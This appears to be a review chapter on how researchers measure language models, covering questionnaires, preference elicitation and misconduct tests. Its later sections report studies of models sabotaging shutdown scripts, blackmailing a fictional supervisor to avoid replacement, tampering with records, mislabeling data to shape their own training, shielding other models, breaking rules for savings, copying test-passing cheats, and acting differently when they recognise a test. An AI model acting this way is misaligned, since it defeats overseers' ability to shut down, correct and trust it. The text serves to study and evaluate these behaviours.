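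Passing results also need controls. One is to include items for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as Strachan's group did with its three versions of each story. For false-belief tests, the usual control is a true-belief story, in which Anne moves a different object and Sally's belief about the marble stays correct. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends such stories as a baseline, because a model that fails them may not be following the text. Kosinski's study had control trials, but *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a reply to it by Pang, Pang and colleagues, calls for more of them and for converging evidence from different methods, as in research on animals.

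### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most of these studies compare scores before and after an alteration. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency itself as the score. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, some as text and some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

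The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Mistakes about what a picture shows made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

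Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the answers are independent, a model will get four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%. The stricter criterion lowers the score of any model that makes occasional mistakes, even if the changes of wording don't affect it.

The 85.8% also applies only to easy questions on which models were already known to make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a person. The exam has no questions in its planned category for analogies, so it provides no evidence about letter strings.

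Its design allows a comparison that most altered-item tests lack, because it scores repeated tries at the same question as well as whole families of variants. If a model fails as often on repeats of one question as on variants of it, its errors come mainly from the random choice of tokens rather than from the wording. Someone who asks a model one original and one altered question, once each, can't tell which of these caused a change in the answer. Ullman avoided this problem by reading off probabilities instead of sampling answers.

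## Questionnaires on personality, politics and values given to language models

Unlike the reasoning tests, questionnaires on personality or politics have no right answers. If a model agrees with a statement in one format and disagrees with it in another, neither answer is a mistake, and the researcher has to decide which, if either, describes the model.

Most of these questionnaires were written for people. The IPIP-NEO, for example, measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with 300 short statements to rate. To give it to a model, the researcher puts each statement into a prompt along with the rating scale. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used instructions such as "please rate your agreement on a scale from A to E" and recorded the option the model gave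 the highest probability. Each statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

A model may answer a questionnaire consistently in one format but express a different position when the format changes. Even if its position stays the same across formats, its score may not predict how it behaves when carrying out a task. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for consistency within a format, across formats, and between answers and behaviour.

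### Why reliability in people does not carry over

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if its measurements are consistent. They usually check whether answers to different statements about the same trait correlate. But answers also correlate if some respondents tend to agree with everything, so good questionnaires include reversed statements. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

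Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design to separate the trait from the habit. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary statements, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" scores 4 for neuroticism and has an agreement bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to both scores 3 for neuroticism and has an agreement bias of 1. Both would score 4 for neuroticism on a questionnaire without reversed statements.

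Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and compared them with 20,993 people. People who averaged high on the ordinary statements tended to average low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. The researchers estimate that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but most still gave noticeably different profiles on the two kinds of statement.

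The researchers also examined 29 personality and risk-taking measures. On those with few or no reversed statements, the models' answers had reliability scores of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, reliability fell to about zero. The same happened with behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries labelled A and B, where a model can favour a label instead of a level of risk. In people, reliability depended much less on the balance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) calls the underlying requirement measurement invariance, meaning that a test must measure the same thing in two groups before anyone can compare their scores.

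These figures concern differences between models. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, the models would differ little in neuroticism, even if each were calm in every setting. But the models' estimates clustered near the middle of the scale on all five traits, which doesn't look like a shared, strongly trained personality.

### One model playing many characters

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same questionnaire. They gave it to 18 models, using 1,250 prompts for each that combined 50 short biographies, five instructions and five ways of presenting the scale. GPT-4o's scores on the IPIP-NEO had an average correlation of 0.90 with its scores on a shorter Big Five questionnaire. For Llama 2 models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), the correlation was about zero. Among instruction-tuned models,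 larger ones generally did better.

The two studies differ in what they count as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues treat a model in its default state as the respondent, while Serapio-García and colleagues treat each of 1,250 prompts given to the same model as a separate one. High reliability in the second study means that the answers about extraversion rise or fall together when the prompt changes. This requires the scores to vary, because identical answers to every prompt would leave no variation to correlate. The IPIP-NEO is also nearly balanced, so a habit of agreeing would not easily produce this result. The study is good evidence that large instruction-tuned models can portray a consistent character, but it doesn't imply that they have a stable personality when the prompt contains no biography.

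To validate the scores, the researchers correlated them with 11 other questionnaire measures, including aggression and creativity. The study also found that models told to adopt a personality wrote social media posts to match, which tests how well they follow a description. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García said the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world, but correlations between questionnaires cannot establish that.

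### The Political Compass in several formats

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

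Ten models received each statement with the question "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and four answer options, but no instruction to pick one. A version of Mistral 7B chose an option most often, for 75.8% of the statements. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together did so once in 248 answers. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 included a remark that the model could not hold opinions, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

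The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, whose effects varied by model. One told the model that it had to choose an option "or I will lose my job." With forcing, the GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned a lost job.

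Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 then answered ten wordings of the question, each with the lost-job instruction. Neutral rewording changed the results a great deal, though it had barely moved the shape bias of a vision-language model. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. These two positions are further apart than those the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

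Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same for 23 statements. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement. On the economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right.

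This one-sided pattern could come from a tendency to agree in multiple choice or to disagree in opinion pieces, rather than from different politics. If so, the apparent move to the right would depend on which statements were worded in a left-wing way. Pairing each statement with its opposite would have helped separate these explanations.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. The results from the ten wordings are consistent with that defence.

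*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also limits its conclusions to positions on this test. A model's general direction may thus be fairly stable on multiple-choice questions, while its exact position and its response to a given statement are not.

### Cultural values and cover letters

Other researchers use surveys to find out which country's values a model's answers resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not measure how far people's answers shift under the same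 changes, so it does not show how much less stable the models are than people.

A second experiment looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 pairs. The table gives the smallest and largest effects across six cultural dimensions.

| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
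|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters together or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 0.015 | 0.770 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the study used one formula for changes with two versions and another for changes with three. The two largest effects also come from the most substantive changes. A hiring manager and an applicant may reasonably want different things from a letter, and written reasoning can change how a model arrives at its answer. Changing the length of the scale is closer to a pure change of format, and its effects were small.

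### Preferences recovered from pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more order in models' answers by asking them to choose between two outcomes. Their prompt describes both outcomes, asks which one the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the two options.

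From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, with Φ(0) = 50%, Φ(1) = 84% and Φ(2) = 98%. Suppose a model chooses less poverty over $500,000 in 84% of trials, and $500,000 over a kayak in 84%. If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit both results. They predict that the model will choose less poverty over the kayak 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the utilities fit badly. If it usually prefers the kayak, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can represent them.

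Random pairwise choices among three outcomes would form a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence of consistency beyond the two-option format, though naming a painting is still a stated choice.

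Swapping the order of the options serves the same purpose as reversing statements in a questionnaire. A model that always answers "A" picks a given option every time in one order and never in the other, so the average is 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference, because averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better. The same pattern could also come from a response bias that determines the answer when the preference is weak, and averaging would remove the effect of order in either case.

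The most widely discussed conclusion was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers derived this ratio by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. Modest differences in utility can produce such ratios. If a is 0.5 for both countries and the b values differ by 1.15, the ratio is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. With the variances from the example above, the model would choose the favoured country 87% of the time when the number of lives was the same for both.

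Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with GPT-4o, using rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. They concluded that the forced format had largely created the preferences. However, they had presented each pair in both directions, so an indifferent model with a fixed answering habit should have favoured no country on the four-point scale. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a tendency that appeared when it had to choose, and its neutral answers don't show what it would do without a neutral option.

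The studies differ in which variations they tested, which explains part of their disagreement:

| Study | Varied | Did not vary or include |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Biography, instructions, presentation of the scale | Free-text answers to the questionnaire |
| Röttger and colleagues | Forcing, wording, multiple choice or free text | Order of the options |
| Khan and colleagues | Option order, answer type, scale length, role, reasoning, neutral option | Free-text answers without a rating |
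| Mazeika and colleagues | Option order, language, typing errors, wording, labels, preceding computer code | A neutral option |

Mazeika and colleagues ran most of their format checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities remained highly correlated across formats. A high correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes partly reflects easy comparisons, such as $10 against $500,000. It could hide large changes in a few close comparisons, including those between countries.

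### Self-reports and conduct

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. The tasks included a card game that rewards and punishes risk, a test of stereotyped word associations, factual questions with confidence ratings, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links went in the human direction. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

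This was a demanding test, because broad traits only weakly predict particular actions even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. They tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each under 54 slightly different conditions.

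When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intention or attitude and conduct was 0.25 over all four tasks. It was 0.40 without the word-association task, which is about as high as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
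|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation. Self-reports about giving in to the user were fairly similar in the two set-ups, but behaviour was not, apparently because the questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The word-association result was stable but reversed, since models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the link with behaviour.

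Even a questionnaire designed for language models rather than people can be reliable and still predict behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits such as refusing too often and adding unrequested disclaimers. Its 300 items yielded five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing. The highest correlation for any factor was 0.40, for wordiness.

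Contreras also had language models rate the samples. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, and differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against another model's ratings could therefore overestimate how well it predicts what users will see.

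## Tests of shutdown resistance, blackmail and cheating by language models

Because self-reports predict a model's conduct poorly, safety researchers usually stage a situation in which the model could misbehave and count how often it does. They want to measure propensity, which is how often, across a stated range of situations, a model does something it is able to do. These counts also depend heavily on wording. In one experiment, a model immediately complied with a shutdown in 7% of runs with the original wording and in 100% with a few extra sentences.

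### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and control of a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. A model could allow the shutdown, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. The group reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

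Those runs included no instruction about how to respond to a shutdown. When Palisade added "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI reasoning models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down can't finish the problems. Palisade then tried four clearer versions. The strongest said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini, for example, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

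Palisade had also made other changes that raised resistance, so the 47% isn't directly comparable with rates from the first runs. The change that raised it most was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so the move should have lowered resistance.

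In another variant, Palisade told the model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again. Every model tested resisted shutdown more often. This could suggest a wish to survive, but Palisade thought the models probably recognised the story as fiction. A commenter on the post rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that awarded points for shutting down when notified. Under that rule, a similar warning made no appreciable difference. The commenter took this as evidence that the models were trying to score well on the task rather than to survive.

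### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. When the model failed to comply despite a warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the problems or at least save its progress. The researchers then varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
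|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and to keep asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 93% in the first row is Gemini's failure rate, not the rate at which it sabotaged the script. Any action other than asking for the next problem counted as a failure here, including reading a file or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

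As Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the third version also changed two things at once by telling the model both what to prioritise and how to shut itself down. The researchers added the shutdown instructions because some of the earlier failures were misunderstandings, in which Gemini stopped issuing commands, apparently believing that this was how to accept the shutdown.

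The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. In the same test, they found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than their own. The two groups' results differed partly because their prompts were worded differently, so the results are compatible.

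Palisade's later paper, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), covered 13 models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 initially resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown mattered more than the current task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and saying that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that Palisade responded to the charge of ambiguity by saying that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions.

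The two sides disagree less about the cause of the behaviour than the exchange suggests. A member of Palisade wrote under the original post that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and mostly not one the group found convincing. The two sides differ more on what it would mean if the models were just trying to finish their task. Many goals are easier to achieve if the system pursuing them stays switched on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths fits that idea even if it places no value on survival.

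An instruction that reliably overrides such reasoning would give developers considerable control, but they could not write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task involving no significant harm, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4.

A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), inserts shutdown requests into software work, using three collections of tasks, seven models and six kinds of interruption. It covers more situations than the maths problems, but it only measures what happens after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to make the request would get a perfect score.

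Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of whether seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, would protect other models. The results suggest that a model supervising another may not assess it accurately if a poor review could lead to the other model's shutdown.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models. A model had access to a fictional company's email, where it could read that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a news report from the time, gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for GPT-4.1.

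The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was the model's only way to protect its goal. They acknowledged that a real situation would offer other options, such as trying to persuade the supervisor, and Anthropic said the results did not reflect typical or likely behaviour in current use. The 96% rate therefore applies to one situation with those options removed. One of the researchers, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, attributed the lack of real cases to the limited permissions of AI agents at the time, many of which could read emails but not send them. He also reported that prompts developed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without changes, produced the behaviour in models from four other companies, so the result was not specific to that model.

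The scenario threatened the model with replacement and gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, the threat alone sometimes led to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and explicit safety warnings did not prevent it. In *From 8B to Frontier*, a set of retests from May 2026, DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 72% of runs with both the threat and the conflicting goal, and in 24% of runs with only the threat. Much smaller models almost never did so when given only the threat.

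The content of the goal also affects how often models blackmail. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes tests on specially trained Qwen models, which blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs without a goal. When the system prompt gave them a goal that put results above ethics, they did so in 23 of 60. With three other goals in the system prompt, they did so in 19 of 180 runs, a lower rate than with no goal, so having a goal did not by itself make these models more likely to blackmail.

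### Retests on newer models

The May 2026 retests covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs of each version. The table compares blackmail rates with and without an instruction not to jeopardise human safety.

| Model | No safety instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
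| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Adding a one-sentence safety instruction reversed the order of two models. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed less often than GPT-4.1 without the instruction, but eight times as often with it. Permissive instructions raised the rate in some models. Telling Ministral 8B that all strategies were acceptable raised its rate from 18% to 68%.

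The researchers also tested ten models in two other scenarios, one about leaking confidential documents and one about letting a person die by cancelling a call for help.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking | Letting a person die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

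Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored zero for blackmail, but for different reasons. The researchers judged that Qwen couldn't carry out the plan coherently, whereas Claude recognised the opportunity and refused. A score of zero is evidence of restraint only if the model is capable of blackmail. Differences between scenarios are harder to interpret, because the scenarios also had different characters, emails and software tools.

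Claude's results improved after Anthropic changed its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. This may be partly because the models suspected they were being tested. In the company's experiments, training on situations very similar to the test could reduce blackmail significantly but did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

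Anthropic had more success training on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These examples were much less like the test, but they reduced misconduct on it as much as the best close imitations did, with about one twenty-eighth of the training text. They also improved results on the broader assessment.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, a company founder asks the model to alter records that show a suspicious payment to himself. GPT-5.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the May retests, tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

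Claude models did worse in a test where they had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When told instead that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage the labelled behaviour, its error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer were the same in both versions, which is good evidence that the stated consequence influenced the label.

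A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies then contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. Counting only wrong labels would miss the increase in replies without a valid label.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that produced failures, often adjusting the details for particular models, so a model with a low failure rate might fail more often in a version they did not try. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14% in the same scenario.

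### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that much of the research on misconduct by models was not rigorous enough to show whether they scheme, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

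A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could form sentences, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One of Nim's longest utterances was a string of 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, with no apparent grammar. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

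Summerfield and colleagues saw similar problems in research on scheming. They argued that it relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions, had vague theories and often described outputs in terms of beliefs and desires. In the blackmail study, for instance, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They thought such a design could show that a model is capable of harmful behaviour, but revealed little about how likely that behaviour is in other situations.

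For the shutdown tests, they suggested a control with a harmless subject. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat if the model wavered between them, because it would be responding to conflicting information. A model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down may also be responding to conflicting information.

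The complaint about anecdotes fits these two studies less well than the complaint about controls, since 79 in 100 is a measured rate. Palisade and Google DeepMind later changed the wording, which is the kind of control the critics wanted. The results support the critics' suspicion that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, but Grok 4's 72% shows that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown didn't always resolve the conflict.

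Summerfield and colleagues also answered objections they expected. One is that a single example matters if the worst case would be catastrophic. They replied that an example can reveal a possible danger, but only repeated trials can show whether it reflects a lasting tendency. Another is that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They replied that the importance of an outcome should not affect how people assess the evidence for it. They conceded that AI develops much faster than apes do, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before running every control.

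The critics are less convincing in answering another objection, that a model's propensity to scheme hardly matters if it is capable of scheming. They replied that capability without propensity is a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true of a fully compliant model, but a safety instruction made no difference to DeepSeek Chat's blackmail rate, so whether instructions work has to be measured for each model.

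### A rule and its price

Some misconduct tests use ordinary office work instead of dramatic stories. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier under three wordings.

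| Model | Certification required | Required, with a small fine | Regulation mentioned without a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

A test with only the first wording would have found no difference between these models. Adding a penalty made three of them less likely to obey the rule. The fine was $2,400, the same as the extra cost of the certified supplier, and the prompt described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the rule would save money on average. If the chance of an audit were 10%, the expected fine would be $240. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

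The third column is weaker evidence of misconduct, because the neutral wording mentions a regulation without stating what the buyer must do. Under identical regulatory conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the 12 models. Pressure from managers and employees also led to many violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 cases, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so these results are better evidence of how models weigh rules against savings than of secret scheming.

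### Cheating after a teammate cheats

A model's behaviour can also depend on its exposure to other models' behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, each a single working session of a model. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

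Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer who tested agents only on their own would not have seen this difference.

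Unlike agents working alone, however, those in a team both saw a teammate's cheat and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing about the tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%. Seeing the cheat therefore had a large effect by itself, but Luna's rise from 7% alone to 94% in a team overstates that effect.

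An accepted cheat may give other agents permission to cheat, show them how to pass the test, or both. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. But many agents copied cheats that had never been approved. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

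The effect sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% against 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating also depended on the task.

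Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting. He cites another 2026 study, *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems*, in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

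## Models that recognise they are being tested

In the misconduct tests, behaviour changed when researchers reworded an instruction or showed the model a teammate cheating. Behaviour can also change because the model recognises that its input is probably a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Nothing suggests that this matters for ResNet-50 when it classifies a picture of a cat with elephant skin. But a language model has learned from text that includes exam questions, benchmarks and articles about AI safety tests, so it may well link a staged scenario to them.

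Suppose the invoice-processing model misuses a colleague's password, found in an open file, in 1% of the jobs it classifies as tests and 20% of the jobs it classifies as real. If it classifies 90% of the mock jobs but only 10% of the real jobs as tests, the testers will measure a misuse rate of 2.9%, while the rate in the company's real jobs will be 18.1%.

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, may mention unprompted that it is being tested, and may act differently because it recognises the test. These three are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measurement.

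### Telling tests from real use

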